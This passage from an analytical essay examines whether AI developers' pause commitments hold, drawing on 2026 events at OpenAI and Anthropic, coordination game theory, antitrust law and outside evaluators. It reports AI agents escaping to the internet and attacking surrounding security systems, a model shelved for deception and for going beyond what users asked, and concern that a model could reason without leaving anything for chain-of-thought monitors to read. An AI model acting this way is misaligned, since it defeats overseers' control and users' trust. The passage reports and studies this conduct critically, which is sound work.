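The threshold may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's two-week pause. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. When OpenAI announced the pause, it named both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack, but it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack.

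The threshold cannot have started the two-week pause, which began in late July, because OpenAI did not make its finding about Astra until August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) also says that, after the attack, the company paused the training to make its systems more secure. The threshold may still have affected what happened after the pause began.

| What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters | July incident |
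| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | July incident |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Critical threshold |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Critical threshold |
| Held back the largest training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Limited access to Astra's hacking abilities | Critical threshold |

The threshold therefore limited Astra's development without stopping it entirely. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout August, except during any remaining days of the two-week pause.

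It is debatable whether this complied with the framework's requirement to halt development. In August OpenAI had only provisionally found that Astra was Critical. When it confirmed the finding, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were ready, so it never publicly held that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate at the same time. It had also restarted the large training run four days before the confirmation.

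In OpenAI's defence, it tightened security as soon as it had the provisional finding, when it could have used the ambiguity as a reason to do nothing until it had proof.

OpenAI also announced in August, while its largest run was still on hold, that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the revision as part of a broader tightening. The stated aim was to cover training as well as release, so it does not look like the Pentagon's old habit of raising a baseline to avoid a breach. However, OpenAI could also loosen the framework during a pause.

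### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

The main evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of these requests. OpenAI also had other protections, including systems that monitor users' requests.

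Another test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. This is reassuring about the behaviour seen in July, but OpenAI designed the test with that incident in mind, so it may have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That made the assessment less dependent on OpenAI, but the company still made the decision. Developers can opt out of such testing, and Anthropic reportedly left the institute out when it prepared Claude Mythos 5.1.

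Critics objected that Astra weakened one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that Astra could solve hard competition maths problems without writing out its reasoning, which would leave monitors unable to read it. OpenAI's monitors also check a model's actions and internal activity, so they do not rely entirely on its written reasoning. Still, this is a serious objection to using monitoring to justify a model's release.

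### The second halt

On 20 September an OpenAI agent again gained unauthorised access to the internet during a test. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it had stopped all use of its most capable models in the meantime. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

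OpenAI again did not cite a capability threshold. But it did publish conditions for resuming, which was better than deciding privately when to end a pause. The conditions were still loose, since OpenAI did not specify how much red-teaming it would do or what result would count as a pass, and it would judge the results itself.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had first tightened security and barred internet access for frontier training. The halt therefore lasted at most 33 days, though some work may have restarted earlier.

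Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not disclosed any such attempt, and had not responded to questions about it when Kahn reported the claim. If Transluce was right, OpenAI's disclosures were an incomplete basis for judging whether its pause was long enough.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

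On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users asked without checking with them. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This case comes closest to a termination. OpenAI abandoned a finished product a few weeks before launch because of the model's behaviour, not because it had a dangerous ability of the kind that capability thresholds measure. But the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI evidently had an internal standard, but outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of it or whether the company had set it beforehand.

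The timing makes the decision harder to interpret. OpenAI had disclosed its second escape only three days earlier, so releasing a model with similar faults would have looked reckless. It might have released the same model if there had been no recent escape.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay did not follow an incident, and he wrote that Anthropic had acted "proactively" (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

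Anthropic had reported meeting its threshold for automated research earlier that month, but Amodei did not attribute the delay to this. He wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. Adopting a higher standard and waiting to meet it shows some restraint, but outsiders would need to know the standard to judge whether Anthropic had met it by January.

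Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. How much the delay would really set the company back depends on what it does in the meantime. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time for their later training anyway.

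Others replied that faking a pause would be a foolish risk for Anthropic, because an employee would probably expose it. They also pointed to the company's other sacrifices. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety projects. That would be a lot to give up to disguise a normal gap between training runs, but it does not show that the pause lengthened the gap.

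Amodei's other promise is a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) describes the wait as experimental and reports that Amodei sees it as a small first step towards a speed limit. This stopping rule is unusual because the wait begins whenever Anthropic finishes such a model, whether or not anyone finds it dangerous, though the company still decides which models advance the frontier.

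The rule will probably slow research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the old model while they wait. If the new model would let them work 20 per cent faster, they lose 20 per cent of 14 days' work at the old pace, or slightly less than three days. The wait would matter more if a new model made research several times faster, and Anthropic would also be most tempted to drop the rule then.

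### Real costs or brief pauses?

| Event | Written criterion | What stopped | For how long | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's level 3, May 2025 | Capability threshold | Nothing | – | – |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | None cited | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Stronger security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | None cited | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Up to several weeks; some continued | New monitoring and testing practices |
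| Astra, August 2026 | Capability threshold | Insecure Astra work; the largest run, at least partly | Until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's new security requirements |
| OpenAI, after 20 September | None cited | Training and internal use of top models | At most 33 days | A fix, more red-teaming and no internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unpublished internal standard | Release | Permanently | – |
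| Anthropic's next model | Unpublished higher standard | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Expected to start in January |

One reading of this record is that safety frameworks now constrain developers. A company that ignored its framework would probably not have announced that its next product might be Critical, used so much computing power to monitor it, or restricted some of its most valuable features. OpenAI also slowed down while its main rival was arguing that it did not need to. This counts against the prediction that competition would make such policies worthless.

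But Astra is the only case in the table in which a capability threshold held anything back. Developers gave something up in the other pauses, which shows that they will sometimes put safety first, but not that their frameworks make them do so. The pauses may also have had commercial benefits. Both companies were preparing to go public, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers to each other.

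The record better fits the other reading, that developers paused briefly, at their own discretion, and resumed when they chose. Each company judged the danger, set the conditions for resuming and decided whether it had met them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of both companies that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions".

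If a company can fix a security problem in two weeks, it has little reason to pause for two months. But OpenAI was too optimistic when it decided to resume after the Hugging Face attack. Another agent got onto the internet through a gap in the controls 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new security requirements.

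## Would a conditional pause in AI hold better or worse than these rules?

Pausing AI development for a few weeks should be easier than ending a state programme, because the developer keeps everything it has built. A pause of several months would probably hold worse than the state's rules if only one developer observed it, since its rivals would take its customers. It would be much easier to keep if all the leading developers had to stop together and could check on one another. In September 2026 the heads of four American developers said they wanted a slower pace, but they have not agreed on how to achieve it.

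### How the two kinds of stop differ

A conditional pause would require a developer to hold back a model because it is highly capable, whereas governments stop programmes that are late, over budget or broken. That model is probably the company's best product, so weighing only future costs and benefits, which leads officials to waive cost limits, would favour continuing even more strongly. The company's calculation would also leave out most of the danger, because the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, while a government pays for its own overruns.

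Success does make stopping easier in one way. People often stick with failing projects to prove that their first decision was right, but a developer that pauses a very capable model has no failure to explain. The pause may even impress investors. These effects probably help a little, but not enough to outweigh months of lost sales.

Danger is also harder to measure than cost, because an overrun eventually shows up in the accounts, while a capability threshold concerns harm that may never happen. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, could not establish whether its models had crossed such a threshold. A company that wants to continue development will therefore have plenty of real uncertainty to cite.

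Competition makes an AI pause harder to keep in one way and easier in another. If the Pentagon stops work on a missile for six months, no competitor sells the armed forces another one, but an AI developer that stops for six months may lose its lead. Officials often continue a programme because nothing else can do the job. AI developers can rarely use that excuse, because their customers can keep using the old model or switch to another company's. However, the presence of rivals also means that a pause by one company does little for safety if another is just as close to the danger.

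A pause has the advantage of being short. Cancelling a spacecraft breaks up the team and strands half-built hardware, while a paused model can stay on a server until work resumes. A mistaken pause therefore delays work by weeks, whereas ending the National Ignition Facility's fusion work in 2012 would have prevented its eventual success. But a pause needs a rule for ending it as well as for starting it. Without one, the developer has to decide again every week not to resume, and it loses more with each week of waiting if rivals are catching up.

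There is also less time to act in AI. The Pentagon can take more than eight months to certify a weapons programme that is in breach. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Even if that is far too pessimistic, a process as slow as the Pentagon's would be of little use for models that developers replace every few months.

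### Two developers and an inspector

Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally advanced, and each expects to earn 10 from its next model. A three-month pause costs a developer 1 in delayed sales. If it pauses alone, it also loses customers worth 4 to its rival. Each developer that does not pause adds 3 to each company's expected losses from an accident.

| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
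| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 11, B gets 2 |
| A pauses | A gets 2, B gets 11 | A gets 9, B gets 9 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by continuing than by pausing. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 4 each, although they would get 9 each if they paused together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's position in these terms.

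Suppose A and B now agree to pause and let an inspector in. If the inspector catches A working secretly, B resumes at once and both end up with 4. If the inspector misses it, A gets 11. With an even chance of detection, cheating is worth 7.5 on average, less than the 9 from keeping the agreement. Any chance of detection above two in seven, about 29 per cent, is enough to make cheating worth less than keeping the agreement. The inspector can therefore miss most cheating, but reports must arrive before the three months are over, because after that A keeps its gains.

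Verification cannot help if one developer thinks the danger is imaginary. For that developer, continuing together is worth 10 and pausing together is worth 9, so it will refuse to sign. The same problem arises if the companies would bear little of the harm themselves. If each developer that continued added only 0.5 to both companies' expected losses, each company would get 9 whether both continued or both paused, so they would have no reason to agree to a pause, even if it made everyone else much safer. In that case, only a government could make them stop.

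### The attempt at joint restraint

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures and reproduced a tally of 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. The signatories included almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and about 2 per cent of Google's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

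The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A blunter text would probably have attracted fewer of the senior signatories whose names made this one newsworthy.

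The chief executives went further on 12 September. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies that day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed next, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

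None of the replies that Berkowitz quotes named a starting date, a length or a way to check on the others, which are the details that matter in the example. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the appeal was just an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a partial answer. But Sacks was in effect asking each company to accept the example's 2 when it could have 4, so a refusal would not have proved the executives insincere.

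### May competitors agree to pause?

Six days after the statements, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They also cite the July statement as evidence, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

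Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. Both can be right, because a company can improve its own safety without a waiver but may need one to make a binding deal with a rival.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause might break American antitrust law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification, and a joint pause looks a lot like one of these. Even a court willing to weigh the benefits might not accept safety as one of them, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's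 argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Felstead tests the law on a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. The developer tells the others, which pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
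5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that everyone knew in advance.

In the two-developer example, step 3 turns one developer's pause into a joint pause. It should also make developers more willing to admit that a model has failed, because they would not fall behind by doing so.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is hardly any agreement to challenge, but each has little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract to pause would be the most effective arrangement and the easiest to rule illegal. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, fall in between. Felstead concludes that the features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. By that standard,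 the September statements seem too vague to be much of an agreement or to restrain anyone.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows support for the scheme's aim, but not necessarily for letting one company's test result stop another company's work. A developer whose own model had passed would be tempted to dispute the result, and tests as ambiguous as Anthropic's would make that easier.

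Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead saw no sign of such a law in June, and President Trump has since rejected calls for regulation. Instead, on 29 September, he and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no binding rules.

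### Who would measure?

The evaluator METR has had two different roles at Anthropic. In the first, it reviewed part of a company risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

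That reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable, but a pause commitment needs a measurement that still works when a model is actually dangerous.

The terms of the October review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or blocked its publication. It did neither, but an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is poorly placed to announce that the company must stop.

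In the second role, METR's staff work inside the company. In September, Amodei had proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that by mid-October six METR staff had company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material affected the conclusions.

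In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

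The objection about authority is correct, and more access will not fix it. The Pentagon's cost estimators had plenty of access to the logistics system ECSS, but officials could overrule them. The objection about closeness is less convincing after METR published blunt criticism in October. As for staffing, six people cannot follow everything at a company with more than 5,000 employees.

An inspector with a staff pass might still be able to verify a pause, because they would only have to find out whether a large training run is under way. That is fairly easy, whereas judging whether a model is dangerous takes tests, forecasts and a good deal of argument. But the inspector would have to be inside every company in the agreement. Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). There is also a precedent for a shared evaluator,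 since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### A government power to block

Amodei prefers legislation as a remedy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By November he wanted the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, through a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

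A regulator should find it easier to stop a company's model than the Secretary of Defense does to stop a weapon, because the regulator has not spent years defending the model and its own plans do not depend on it. Events in 2026 give this some support. Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Nolan describes these interventions as having "few rules or transparency", so although they show that a government can act quickly, they are not evidence that it would follow a written criterion.

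The government also has reasons to avoid a pause. It wants to stay ahead of China, and Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI. An official with the power to block a model could exempt one too, much as the Secretary of Defense lets weapons programmes continue after they breach their cost limits by certifying them.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explores a stricter version, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the law would set a maximum. The research group gives the example of a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it admits is enormously high compared with the one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that regulators allow for aircraft. A risk limit would reward companies for real safety improvements. However, the assessors' figures would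 be partly guesswork, and the limit would give little protection if nobody could show that a figure was wrong. Companies would also press for lower figures, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

### Speed limits

A speed limit avoids much of that argument because it does not depend on proving that a model is dangerous. Amodei suggests that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time such a wait would gain:

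| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, Anthropic's own rule | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. They assume that developers repeat the wait for each new model, so the delays accumulate. By contrast, Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

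The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could try to improve its models in steps too small to count. The manager who cut a helicopter order to stay below a Nunn-McCurdy threshold did something similar. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

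The AI Futures Project proposes a longer wait of about nine months, or limits on how companies use their computing power. Under one version, a company would devote at least 70 per cent of it to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors could check these shares without judging how dangerous any model was. But most of the delay would come while models were still relatively weak, when it is less valuable.

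Passing any such rule could take a long time. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no government has ever used existing American statutes to slow a technology. The Defense Production Act, for instance, exists to make factories produce more. Even if courts accepted a new interpretation, writing the rule would routinely take 12 to 24 months, and companies could then sue to block it.

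### Pausing early and negotiating with China

Lifland thinks all of this is too little. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

He reasons that making very powerful AI safe will probably take many years, much longer than the American lead. AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. So a purely American pause could gain a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain decades.

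Amodei agrees that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone, but he rejects a pause and wants international agreements that start small. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a shared limit on the pace of AI development harder still. His position is slightly at odds with a June essay in which the Anthropic Institute, part of his own company, expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

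An early pause has the advantage that nobody has to agree a threshold has been crossed. But the American government would have to give up some of its lead before China had promised anything, and there is little sign that it would. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports the president's opposition, although Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

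Verification would also be harder between countries than between companies, because a government can hide a data centre from inspectors more easily than a company can hide one from six people with staff passes. If an agreement lasted for years, unused chips would accumulate, so AI progress could be very fast if the agreement collapsed.

### Should anyone pause at all?

Some critics oppose pausing AI at all, as well as the methods proposed for doing it. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* points out that advances in AI could bring new medicines and plentiful robotic labour. A pause would delay these benefits. It might also harm safety research, because researchers learn about dangerous behaviour by studying capable models and might solve the wrong problems if they could use only old ones. A pause could also move research to countries or companies that take fewer precautions.

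These are good arguments against a long pause that begins regardless of the evidence. They are weaker against a conditional pause, which delays nothing unless a model reaches the threshold and could allow safety research on that model to continue. Delaying new medicines by a few weeks is a real harm, but a small one if the danger is anything like what the developers say it is.

A pause may also do more good if it is saved until models are more capable. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He now thinks six extra months could be decisive, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster.

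But AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that a dangerous milestone has been reached, developers may have passed worse ones. The threshold for a pause therefore has to be low enough to leave time for arguing about whether it has been reached, so some pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary.
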